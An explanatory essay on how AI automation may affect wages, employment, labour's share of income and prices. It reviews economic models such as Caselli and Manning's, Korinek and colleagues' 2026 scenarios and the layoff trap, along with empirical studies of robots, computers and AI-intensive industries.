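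Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall close to zero. For that to happen, he argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people or capital must grow without limit. Scarce land could stop that growth. So could rapid progress, because investors won't keep buying machines that soon become obsolete unless the returns are very high. His warning that a falling share need not reach zero is reasonable, but a drop from today's two-thirds to 20 percent would still be drastic.

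Workers can earn a good living even if their share of a huge economy is tiny. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AI, because otherwise some of them could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. Thompson and colleagues reply that he compares full automation with an economy with none, which doesn't prove that workers would do better than they do today.

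Restrepo acknowledges that the argument also assumes only labour and computing power are scarce. Farmers in a zone without AI would need land, and a robot company would outbid them for a field if it could earn more from it. Restrepo answers that total income from everything except computing power would still rise, but that total includes income from land, so workers who own no land might not benefit. Restrepo also argues that AI could help make land and energy less scarce.

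A single exception to full automation could make a large difference to workers' share of income. For example, *F* might require a physical task that only people can do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if such a task always receives a fixed share of income, say 20 percent, workers keep earning that share forever. If other things are poor substitutes for the task, workers' share instead rises towards 100 percent as everything else becomes plentiful, and if they are good substitutes, it falls to zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes checking AI's work as the exception, because unverified output may be worthless or harmful. That would protect workers only while AI couldn't do the checking.

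Demand for human company seems a more durable exception. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI were as good as the best in the world, always available and never tired. Some people probably would not. Thompson and colleagues say no amount of computing power could replace athletes, because human struggle is much of what fans pay to see. But they add that output could grow without limit even if people kept this work for themselves, so the work could still become a small part of the economy.

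Henry George argued in *Progress and Poverty* that if inventions made labour completely unnecessary, wages and interest would both fall to nothing and landowners would receive everything, because they would need no one's help to get all the wealth that nature provides. People without land could then sell only what landowners still wanted from a human being.

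## Whether displaced workers gain, and whether total spending holds up

A worker gains from automation if his cost of living falls by more than his pay. Suppose people spend a tenth of their income on the product in the running example, and competition lowers its price from $10 to $6. Their cost of living falls by 4 percent, so someone who keeps his job and his pay can buy about 4 percent more. Someone who loses his job making the product and finds another at 15 percent less pay can buy about 11 percent less, even with the lower price. He would break even only if he spent 37.5 percent of his income on things that had become 40 percent cheaper.

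Everyone who buys the product benefits from the lower price, while the loss of pay falls on the few workers who made it. The average worker can therefore gain even when displaced workers lose badly, and most of the theory is about the average worker.

### Why some workers must gain

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, examine the claim that new technology could harm all workers. They start from the usual chain of lower costs, lower prices and new spending, which they admit "might not be watertight", and then build a model of the whole economy. It rests on four main assumptions:

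- Firms compete, so prices equal costs.
- Doubling every input doubles output.
- The interest rate doesn't change.
- Rich and poor people buy the same mix of goods.

They compare the economy before the new technology with the economy after it has fully adjusted. At least one kind of worker must then have a higher real wage, whatever the technology does. If every wage had risen by less than the price of the good whose price rose most, that good's cost would also have risen by less than its price, which can't happen under competition. This is because its other costs are materials and machines, whose prices have risen no faster than its own, and better technology can't have made it costlier to produce.

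Herbert Simon published a simpler version of this result in 1965, which the economics blog Digitopoly describes. In Simon's economy, people make a single good that they can either consume or use as equipment. Suppose a unit sells for $10. Making one takes 0.3 hours of labour at $20 an hour and ties up $40 of equipment for a year, at a cost of 10 percent for interest and wear. Labour then costs $6 and equipment $4. A new method takes half as much labour but $55 of equipment, so at the old wage a unit costs only $8.50. Firms expand and compete for workers until the extra profit is gone, which happens when the wage reaches $30:

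0.15 × $30 + 10% × $55 = $10.

The wage rises by 50 percent, even though the new method saves labour and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers get the whole gain because the economy can make more equipment but not more workers, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's long-run case. The gain could instead come through lower prices. If the wage stayed at $20, the price would fall to $6.67, and an hour's pay would buy as much as it does with the higher wage.

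When there are several kinds of workers, some can lose from automation. Caselli and Manning show that the average real wage still rises if investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Cheaper machines reduce what owners earn from the machines they already have, and owners of new machines earn only what those machines add to output, so the rest of the gain goes to workers.

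The average wage can fall if machines become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In Caselli and Manning's example, a new technology makes machines much more useful in consumer-goods factories but no easier to build. The workers who build machines gain, but the machine owners' income can rise by more than total output, which leaves less for workers as a whole. Hubmer's figures show that equipment has been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods for decades, so this cause of lower wages has usually been absent. A rush to buy chips and electrical equipment could still make machines relatively more expensive for a while.

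### When the result fails

The result holds even if competition is too weak to keep prices down to costs, as long as markups stay the same. But wages can fall if the technology itself raises markups. In Simon's economy, a sole supplier that charged $1.50 a unit for the new method would take the whole saving, and the wage would stay at $20.

The second assumption rules out other inputs that the economy can't make more of. Caselli and Manning note that if robots needed a rare metal, its owners, rather than workers, could receive the gains, much as landowners can.

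The interest rate is probably the weakest point. With the new method, the same workers make twice as many units, and each unit needs more equipment, so the economy needs 2.75 times as much equipment. People may not save enough to fund this unless they earn a higher return. If equipment cost about 12.7 percent a year instead of 10, the wage would stay at $20. At 14 percent, it would fall to about $15. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for interest rates to rise in the long run. But the economist Ben Moll commented on Digitopoly that the result no longer held when he and two colleagues assumed that the supply of capital responds less strongly to its return.

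The comparison also leaves out the transition, which could last for much of a working life. If machines became identical to people, wages and prices in the model would fall to zero. Caselli and Manning concede that the model can't describe how an economy would reach that point.

The result doesn't rule out losses for particular workers, either. Employers might have no use for some kinds of labour even at a wage of zero. Caselli and Manning say that governments could tax the workers who gain and compensate those who lose. They also say that if people can move freely between occupations, pay gaps stay fixed and everyone gains. They think this case fits the data quite well, because employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed only modestly. But they have in mind people choosing an occupation at the start of their careers, and a 50-year-old translator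 can't easily choose again.

### Finding another job

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models how workers move from one kind of job to another. It divides American workers into those in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, and those in other occupations, such as construction and cleaning. Cognitive occupations employ about 62 percent of workers, and in the model AI can take over tasks only in these occupations.

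When AI reduces the need for cognitive workers, their pay adjusts slowly. Each year it closes half the gap between the current wage and the wage that would keep everyone employed, so employers lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage. These workers look for jobs both inside and outside cognitive occupations, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In normal times, searching outside one's own group is only about 17 percent as effective as searching within it. Growing occupations also take time to advertise all the jobs they will eventually need to fill.

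The paper gives three scenarios for the start of 2030 without saying how likely each one is. They differ in how much work AI does, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers rather than helping them. In the two more disruptive scenarios, Korinek and colleagues cut the effectiveness of searching outside one's group to 8 and 4 percent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
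| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage of people with jobs | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total pay | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
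| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

(Figures with a plus or minus sign are real changes compared with an economy without AI.)

In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by almost 10 percent but total pay hardly changes, because the average covers only people with jobs. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. But they note that governments have never made transfers of that size in response to new technology.

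How quickly pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose their jobs or take pay cuts. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted at once, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, those who kept their jobs would earn 2.8 percent more, but 24 percent would be unemployed. So a low unemployment rate would not show that displaced workers were doing well.

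The supply of capital matters as much here as in Simon's example. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, as Caselli and Manning assume, the average wage would rise by 5.6 percent in the substantial scenario and by 30 percent in the extreme one. If each 1 percent rise in the cost of renting capital brought in only 1 percent more capital, the average wage would fall by 1.6 percent in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent in the extreme one. The main scenarios assume that each 1 percent rise brings in 3 percent more capital. Korinek and colleagues admit that this is higher than past saving would suggest, but they argue that a world market finances computing equipment and that companies can build it within a year or two.

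The scenarios are optimistic about people who change occupations. In the model, a laid-off office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that displaced workers who find new jobs lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, mostly when they change occupation. The scenarios also leave out the possibility that unemployed people buy less, which could put other people out of work.

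### A scenario that moved the stock market

That possibility became a public controversy in February 2026, when the investment research firm Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the essay's scenario, AI replaces large numbers of white-collar workers, who then stop spending. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, and American shares fall 38 percent from their peak in October 2026 (Invezz, *Citrini research*, 2026). Brady (2026) described AI in this scenario as fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand.

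The essay calls itself "a scenario, not a prediction", but share prices dropped that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Within two days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the firm accused the essay of ignoring basic macroeconomics. Economists have since published models that clarify the disagreement.

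### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would lay off workers who are also their customers even if they could foresee the consequences, because a firm that automates keeps the whole cost saving while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose an industry of ten identical firms pays $100 a day for each job, and AI can do the work for $40, saving $60. A displaced worker recovers half of his income through a new job or benefits, and workers spend 80 percent of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job then reduces the industry's sales by $40, but the firm that automates loses only a tenth of that, or $4. The firm therefore gains $56, while the industry as a whole gains only $20. Suppose also that the cost of installing AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to automate to $100 a day for the hardest.

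| Firms in the industry | Jobs automated | Change in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | +$2.00 |
| 2 | 40% | $0 |
| 10 | 56% | −$4.48 |

With ten firms, every firm ends up worse off than if none had automated. But each firm does better by automating, regardless of what the others do, so knowing this doesn't help them avoid the outcome. A monopolist automates less because it bears the whole loss of sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation equal to the loss each firm ignores, which is $36 a day per job with ten firms. They argue that a universal basic income would support living standards but would not change firms' incentive to automate.

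The basic model overstates workers' losses because it measures them in dollars. Firms produce as much as before, and the price falls until all their output sells. If the ten firms broke even at first, the price falls by about 22 percent, so workers buy only about 7 percent less of the industry's products even though their income falls by 28 percent.

The basic model also leaves out what happens to the money the ten firms now spend on AI and its installation, about $38 a day per original job. That money is income for other people, but in the model none of it comes back to the industry as sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that wealthy owners already have enough mass-market goods and would buy luxuries instead, and that firms can't quickly switch to making those. This is a good reason to expect trouble for supermarkets and carmakers, but if owners buy more luxuries, spending has only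 moved to other industries. Total spending falls only if owners save more and nobody borrows or invests what they save.

### When owners have enough

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers all pick coconuts and may be better off because fish is cheaper. But when machines take over the coconuts too, the workers have no income and can't buy anything. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200 in total.

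In the model that he builds from this story, people consume some baseline amount whatever their income, plus part of each dollar they earn. Workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners 20 cents. If firms produce only what people will buy, then

output = baseline consumption / (1 − average share of each dollar spent).

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 5% |
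| Average share of each dollar spent | 62% | 23.5% |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Prices fall by 30 percent in this example, but baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40 because people already have most of what they want. It would have to roughly double, to 76.5, to keep output at 100. In general, output shrinks if the share of income that people don't spend grows by a larger factor than baseline consumption does.

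Imas considers the example extreme and expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it, partly because labour's share would have to fall very far before output shrank. His own numbers don't support that reason. With baseline consumption at 40, output shrinks once labour's share falls below about 57 percent, and it falls to 56 percent in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario.

A better reason for doubt is that the model assumes owners' savings disappear. Savings normally pay for investment, which also employs people, so Imas adds investment to the model. When labour's share falls to 5 percent, investment would have to rise from 15 percent to more than 50 percent of output to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to bring this about, output drops to about 37.

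His other reasons also make such a collapse less likely. New products could keep owners spending, much as Trammell expects. Governments would probably act before the economy shrank that much, and Imas suggests a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend.

He also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the economy shrinks for the opposite reason, because people save too little. Young people save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings pay for new capital. As old software makes programmers less valuable, wages fall and so do savings. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started. When people save a larger share of their wages, the same technology leaves them permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to respond.

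### What central banks can do

If owners save more than firms want to invest, a central bank can cut interest rates, which encourages firms to invest and owners to spend. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) compare an economy whose central bank does this with one whose central bank doesn't. Workers in their model spend everything they earn, while owners like to accumulate wealth. Automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and could eventually raise output by 10 percent.

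If the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged, output falls by about 7 percent instead. Owners have no reason to spend or invest more than before, so output shrinks until their larger share of it is worth no more than their old share. Workers lose about 12 percent of their income, because both total output and their share of it fall. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output rises by the full 10 percent, and workers eventually consume about 4.5 percent more than before automation. Workers still lose at first, because the new equipment takes time to build.

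Keeping everyone employed may push up prices for a while. When machines take over tasks, employers will keep the same number of workers only at lower real wages. Since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise for real wages to fall. Overall prices can therefore rise even while automation makes particular products cheaper. Over time the new equipment raises productivity, which pushes prices down again.

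Once the investment boom fades, weak spending by workers may lower the interest rate needed to keep everyone employed. If that rate falls below zero, the central bank may be unable to cut its rate that far. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which would support workers' incomes and make hiring cheaper.

Whether total spending holds up depends mainly on how quickly income moves from workers to people who save more, and on whether investment can absorb those savings. Falling prices help only while people still want more of what has become cheaper. A long slump would also require central banks to run out of ways to stimulate spending and governments to do little in response. Such a slump is possible but much less likely than a period of high unemployment in the occupations that AI affects most.

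### Do data centres take investment from other industries?

The economist Paul Krugman worries about a shortage of capital rather than a shortage of spending. His essay *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026) cites an estimate that a typical large data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Once running, it employs 50 to 150 people. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs in other industries.

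Krugman argues that investment in data centres is displacing other investment. He starts from an estimate that the largest technology companies will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres through 2032, and calculates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects the weaker demand for labour to hold down wages rather than raise unemployment by ten million, and he compares his argument to Ricardo's.

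The figure of ten million is probably a poor measure of the demand for labour, because it counts the people who work at a data centre but not those who use its computing power. A power station also employs few people for what it costs, but factories full of workers run on its electricity. Data centres reduce the demand for labour much more if their customers use AI to replace workers rather than to help them. Some of the money may also come from extra saving or from abroad rather than from other investment.

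The argument about wages is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the number of jobs. If data centres make capital scarcer for everyone else, other workers get less new equipment and their pay grows more slowly. Caselli and Manning exclude this case by holding the interest rate fixed. It is also why the average wage falls in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios when the supply of capital responds weakly.

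Krugman and Citrini Research are unlikely to be right at the same time. If owners were saving more than firms wanted to invest, building data centres would put idle money and workers to use without taking them from other projects. So far the evidence fits Krugman's view better. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that in the first quarter of 2026 business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to American growth, and that in March households saved only 3.6 percent of their income. They read these figures as early signs of strain on consumers, but one would not expect heavy investment and low household saving in an economy with too much saving. If the building boom ended while labour's share of income kept falling, a shortage of spending would become the more serious risk.

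## What earlier automation did to jobs across the economy

An industry can lose workers to machines while the economy as a whole gains jobs. Bessen's research on cotton and steel mills can't establish whether this happened, because the jobs that cheaper cloth created may have been in restaurants or hospitals. Comparing national productivity with national employment doesn't isolate the effect of automation either, because population, trade and government policy change at the same time. Economists have therefore measured the separate steps by which automation affects employment, across many industries or regions, and added up the results.

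### Adding up industries

The broadest study, *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018), covers 28 industries in 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. It estimates how employment changed after an industry's total factor productivity rose. Statisticians use employment figures to calculate productivity, which could create a false link between the two, so the study instead uses productivity growth in the same industry in other countries.

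If an industry's productivity abroad grows by an extra 2.6 percent, its output at home rises by about 1.2 percent and its price falls by about 1.8 percent over about the next five years. Output therefore rises by only about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. That is too little to keep everyone employed, so the industry's workforce shrinks by about 1 percent.

Autor and Salomons then examined how automation in one industry affects jobs in others. They used records of what industries buy from each other to estimate the effects on that industry's customers and suppliers. They also estimated how employment in other industries changes when national output grows, which they call the final demand effect. For the labour share, they added the effect of some industries growing relative to others.

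| Where the effect occurs | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| The industry that becomes more productive | −8.2% | −5.2% |
| Industries that buy from it | +13.1% | −0.4% |
| Industries that sell to it | +1.9% | −2.2% |
| All industries, through final demand | +11.1% | −0.6% |
| Shifts between industries | – | −1.7% |
| Total | +17.8% | −10.0% |

(Predicted effects of productivity growth over 37 years. The labour share changes are percentages of the share itself.)

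The largest employment gain is in customer industries. Telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport contributed a lot to this gain because they sell to service industries that employ many people. Automating a phone network may eliminate some telephone workers' jobs, but cheaper phone service helps thousands of other businesses grow.

The labour share did not recover in this way. It started at about 67 percent of income, so the total in the table is a fall of about 6 percentage points. Customers hired more people but did not spend a larger share of their income on wages. Real hourly wages in these industries still rose by an average of 1.7 percent a year, though the rate slowed from 2.5 percent in the 1970s to 1.1 percent in the 2000s.

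In the 1970s, the labour share did not fall in industries with faster productivity growth, but from the 1980s it did. Autor and Salomons think technology may have become more likely to replace labour. They can't explain why the labour share fell even faster in the 2000s, when productivity growth slowed.

### Doubts about the job gains

The final demand effect is the least certain number in the table. Autor and Salomons find that when national output grows by 1 percent, employment in a typical industry grows by about 0.6 percent. But part of this link probably exists because employment growth raises output, for example when the population rises and more people work. Without the final demand effect, the total gain in employment would fall from 17.8 to 6.8 percent.

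In a comment published with the paper, Richard Rogerson adds that long-run employment also depends on how much people want to work. Higher pay makes work more attractive, but richer people want more free time. If these effects cancel out, as they do in a standard model, productivity growth moves workers between industries without changing the total number of jobs.

In another published comment, John Haltiwanger questions whether the productivity figures measure technology. In the American data, productivity fell over the whole period in 45 percent of industries. Technology surely didn't get worse in that many industries, so measurement errors, regulation or depleted mines must explain much of the decline. He also cites a similar study by Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr, in which productivity growth raised employment even in the industry where it occurred.

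Autor and Salomons checked their productivity results using patents, a more direct sign of new technology. Industries with more patents also had rising output and a falling labour share, but the estimated job losses were mostly too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Neither measure separates automation from other improvements, such as a better crop variety, that raise productivity without taking over workers' tasks.

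### Computers and routine work in Europe

In *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019) studied how computers affected employment in 238 regions of 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. They assumed that computers mainly take over routine tasks, and counted clerks, machine operators and assemblers as routine workers. These made up 22 percent of workers in the average region. After allowing for output, wages and other costs, they estimated that employment grew 2.8 percent a year more slowly in routine occupations than in others.

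Their model divides each region into two sectors. Tradable industries, such as manufacturing and finance, sell to other regions and use computers. Local industries, such as restaurants, schools and construction, use only labour. Computers then affect employment in three ways:

- They replace routine workers in tradable industries.
- They make tradable products cheaper, so people buy more of them and firms need more workers.
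- They raise incomes in the region, and people spend some of the extra money on local services.

| Change in employment, 1999–2010 | Profits spent in the region | Profits spent outside Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Computers replace workers | −6.0 million | −6.0 million |
| People buy more tradable products | +9.1 million | +9.1 million |
| People spend more on local services | +16.6 million | +9.2 million |
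| Total | +19.6 million | +12.2 million |

As in the running example, the result depends on where owners spend their profits. Gregory and colleagues had no data on this, so they calculated both extremes. If all the profits leave Europe, the gain in local services shrinks by almost half, and the total is still positive but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

These are changes in employment after wages adjust. At unchanged wages, employers would have cut 22 million jobs and wanted to fill 83 million new ones. Gregory and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in wages draws only 0.5 percent more labour into work, so much of the extra demand raises pay instead of employment.

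### How firm are the European numbers?

The result depends heavily on one elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch to a region's products when those products become cheaper. Gregory and colleagues put it at 1.5. At that value, for every job lost to computers at unchanged wages, extra purchases create 1.5 jobs in tradable industries. Local industries employ about 1.5 people for each one in tradable industries, so local spending creates another 2.2 jobs.

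If profits stay in the region, employment rises as long as the elasticity is above about 0.4, which is the tradable industries' share of employment. If profits leave Europe, the elasticity has to be close to 1 for employment to rise. Other versions of the estimate range from 0.5 to 2.2, and at the lower end Europe would lose jobs if the profits left. Gregory and colleagues trust the low estimate less because it relies on a weaker statistical method.

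An elasticity between regions may also exaggerate the gain for Europe as a whole. If Bavaria's products become cheaper, some of their new customers will have switched from Lombardy's. If both regions cut their prices equally, neither takes customers from the other. The formula appears to add up each region's gains without subtracting other regions' losses. The published version of the paper, *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (2022), gives more attention to trade between regions and still finds net job growth.

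There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. The 19.6 million jobs would account for most of the 23 million these countries added over the period, and the statistical uncertainty ranges from 4 million to 102 million. Where the model predicted an extra percentage point of growth in a region's employment rate, actual growth was only 0.3 to 0.5 points higher.

The model also assumes that firms keep their markups constant, so prices fall in proportion to costs, and that competing suppliers sell computers at cost. The job counts therefore do not cover cases where a single supplier or the firms themselves keep the saving.

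### Why comparing places can mislead

Studies of industrial robots usually compare places with many robots to places with few. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of robots, but it misses benefits that both kinds of place share.

Suppose robots replace 300 workers in a town that makes cars. Cars become cheaper across the country, and buyers spend the money they save on other things, which creates 200 jobs in the car town and 200 in a similar town without robots. Employment falls by 100 in the first town and rises by 200 in the second. Comparing the towns shows that robots reduced employment in the car town by 300 jobs relative to the other town, even though the two towns together have gained 100.

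The comparison can also be too favourable. If the car town's factories take sales from factories elsewhere, the jobs lost there make the car town look better by comparison.

In a 2020 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from how much its industries had adopted them in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77 percent, relative to less exposed zones.

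They then used a model of trade between the zones to add gains that the comparison misses, including cheaper goods and profits that go to owners elsewhere. This roughly halved the estimated losses. For the country as a whole, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduces the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about three jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent. The effect is therefore still negative after correcting for nationwide price gains, but the size of the correction comes from the model rather than from observed spending.

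### Germany's robots

Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Südekum and Nicole Wößner used a similar method for Germany and found no overall loss of jobs. In the 2017 version of their study, each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, or roughly 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014, but new service jobs made up for the loss. They also compared regions, so their results exclude any jobs created by lower prices across the whole country.

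In Germany, existing manufacturing workers were more likely to stay with their employer where there were more robots, though often in different tasks and sometimes for lower pay. Firms cut employment by hiring fewer young people, much like the firms that adopted GitHub Copilot. Robots raised productivity but not average wages, so labour's share of income fell.

The simple regional comparisons by Gregory and colleagues show a similar shift of jobs into services. In regions that started with more routine work, employment grew more slowly in tradable industries and faster in local ones, with no clear difference in total employment growth.

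It is less clear why robots cost jobs in the United States but not in Germany. German manufacturers export a lot, so foreign buyers may have absorbed more of the extra output, and German unions often accept lower pay in return for job security. Neither explanation accounts for the results of a study of several European Union countries by Francesco Chiacchio, Georgios Petropoulos and David Pichler. Autor and Salomons describe it as confirming the American result for employment but not for wages. Graetz and Michaels, who compared industries instead of places, found that robots raised wages and had no measurable effect on total hours worked.

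### What the evidence supports

Nearly all the studies find job losses in the industries or occupations that machines entered, but their results differ on whether other industries made up for those losses. Even the American estimate of 0.2 percentage points, or one person in 500, is far from mass unemployment. The estimated gains from broader technologies are larger but rest on more assumptions. Earlier technology as a whole does not seem to have reduced total employment, though some kinds of automation probably did.

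The evidence on wages is weaker. Some estimates find that robots lowered pay in the United States, while Graetz and Michaels find higher pay in the countries they studied. Averages can also hide losses like those of German machine operators. The evidence of a falling labour share is more consistent, at least since the 1980s. Autor and Salomons found that the labour share fell without a fall in total employment, as did the German study.

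### From routine work to AI

Most of the new jobs in the European estimates are in local services, which the model assumes computers can't automate. Without the 16.6 million jobs created by local spending, the net gain falls from 19.6 million to about 3 million. AI can already do some of the work in education, health care and public administration, which Gregory and colleagues count as local services. If employers in these services meet extra demand by buying more AI, local spending will create fewer jobs than it did when people bought restaurant meals with the money they saved on cheaper manufactured goods.

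But the customer effect might be stronger. Software, finance and other business services sell to almost every industry, much like the telecommunications and wholesale firms that created so many jobs at their customers' businesses. Cheaper legal advice or programming could help small firms to expand. Whether they would hire people as they grew depends on how much of their own work AI could do.

Speed is another difference. Germany's factories could shrink their workforces slowly by hiring fewer young people, but an employer that adopts AI over a year or two may have to lay people off. Gregory and colleagues' model leaves out the transition, so its 11-year total doesn't show how long anyone waited for work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find the same gap in most such models.

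## What prices and jobs show since generative AI

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagined a world in which everything becomes half as expensive every two years. He argued that because labour is a cost, robots that build houses and AI that teaches and treats patients would make housing, education and health care much cheaper. If prices had begun halving when Altman wrote, $100 of shopping would cost about $14 by December 2026.

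He did not say it would begin at once. He also expected power to shift from labour to capital, and most people to end up worse off unless governments taxed companies and land. The cost of a given level of AI has fallen even faster than he imagined. Altman's *Three Observations* put the fall at about tenfold a year. But overall American consumer prices rose by 3.6 percent over the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Accelerates as AI Investment Relies More on Debt* (2026). That figure uses the PCE index, for which the Federal Reserve's target is a 2 percent annual rise.

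Comparing industries that use a lot of AI with industries that don't is a more useful test of the argument than looking at general inflation, because a war or low interest rates can push up all prices at once. For the argument to hold, automated products only have to get cheaper relative to wages and other products.

### Prices in industries that use AI

In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026), economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, divided 61 private industries into 11 that use AI intensively, according to a Census Bureau survey, and 50 others. They then compared the prices that producers in the two groups charged.

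| Average price growth per year | Before 2022 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |
| Other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |

Prices in the AI-intensive industries rose faster in 2022–23 than before, but their inflation rate increased by 2.3 percentage points less than in other industries. This difference is the study's main estimate and is statistically significant. Prices in the AI-intensive industries rose 3.3 points more slowly than in other industries in 2022–23, but this gap exaggerates the change because they were already rising about a point more slowly before 2022.

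The accounts also express each industry's price growth as the growth in its input costs minus the growth in its productivity. The averages that Highfill and Samuels report imply the following breakdown.

| Change in yearly price growth due to | AI-intensive industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs | −0.1 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Capital costs, including profit | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
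| Energy, materials and services | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Productivity | −1.2 | +0.9 | −2.1 |
| Total | +1.1 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

(Percentage points, 2022–23 compared with earlier years. Figures may not add up because of rounding.)

Productivity accounts for most of the difference, although Highfill and Samuels draw attention to labour and materials costs. It grew faster in the AI-intensive industries and fell in the others, as one would expect if AI were cutting costs. These industries' owners also seem to have received more for their capital while labour costs were restrained, which may mean that savings were only partly passed on to buyers, but the estimate in the capital row is too imprecise to rely on.

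AI probably explains less of the labour row than it seems to. Nearly two-thirds of the difference comes from workers without a degree. In the other industries, the contribution of their pay to price growth rose from 0.5 to 1.2 points a year. AI-intensive industries employ few such workers, so a general rise in their pay would have raised costs less in those industries, whether or not they used AI. If AI were replacing office workers, the effect should be clearest in graduates' pay, but the estimate for graduates isn't statistically significant.

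Timing is an even bigger problem, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and generative AI could have had little effect on prices in the first of the two years. Highfill and Samuels also sorted industries by how much AI they used in 2018 and found a slightly larger gap of 2.4 points. The gap may therefore reflect some older feature of these industries, such as their heavy use of software. Two years is also very little data, and the period was unusual, with high inflation and disrupted supply chains.

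The evidence on labour's share of revenue is similarly fragile. The share fell by about 0.9 percentage points a year in AI-intensive industries in 2022–23 and rose by 0.2 points a year in the others. But compared with its average before 2022, it was a little over a point lower in both groups, and Highfill and Samuels find no significant relationship between AI and the level of the share. A shift away from labour would fit the theory of automation and may turn out to be real, but two years of changes can't establish it.

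Highfill and Samuels say they have not shown that AI caused any of this. They suggest a different explanation, that AI is expensive and firms temporarily underpay their workers to afford it. They can't test this because the accounts don't separately measure what each industry spends on AI.

### A study with the opposite result

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) finds that AI added nearly 0.2 percentage points a year to American inflation on average, with a larger effect in recent years. Abo-Zaid, an economist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, built a quarterly index of AI activity from patents, investment, the services of AI-related capital and data-centre construction, then estimated how inflation moved with the index between 2007 and 2025.

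Highfill and Samuels study the prices of firms that use AI, while most of Abo-Zaid's index tracks the building of AI. A data centre needs chips, cooling equipment and electricity before it saves anyone any work, so building AI would probably raise prices even if using it lowers them. Abo-Zaid's separate results are consistent with this. The estimate rises to almost one point when he uses AI capital alone, but patents have no measurable effect.

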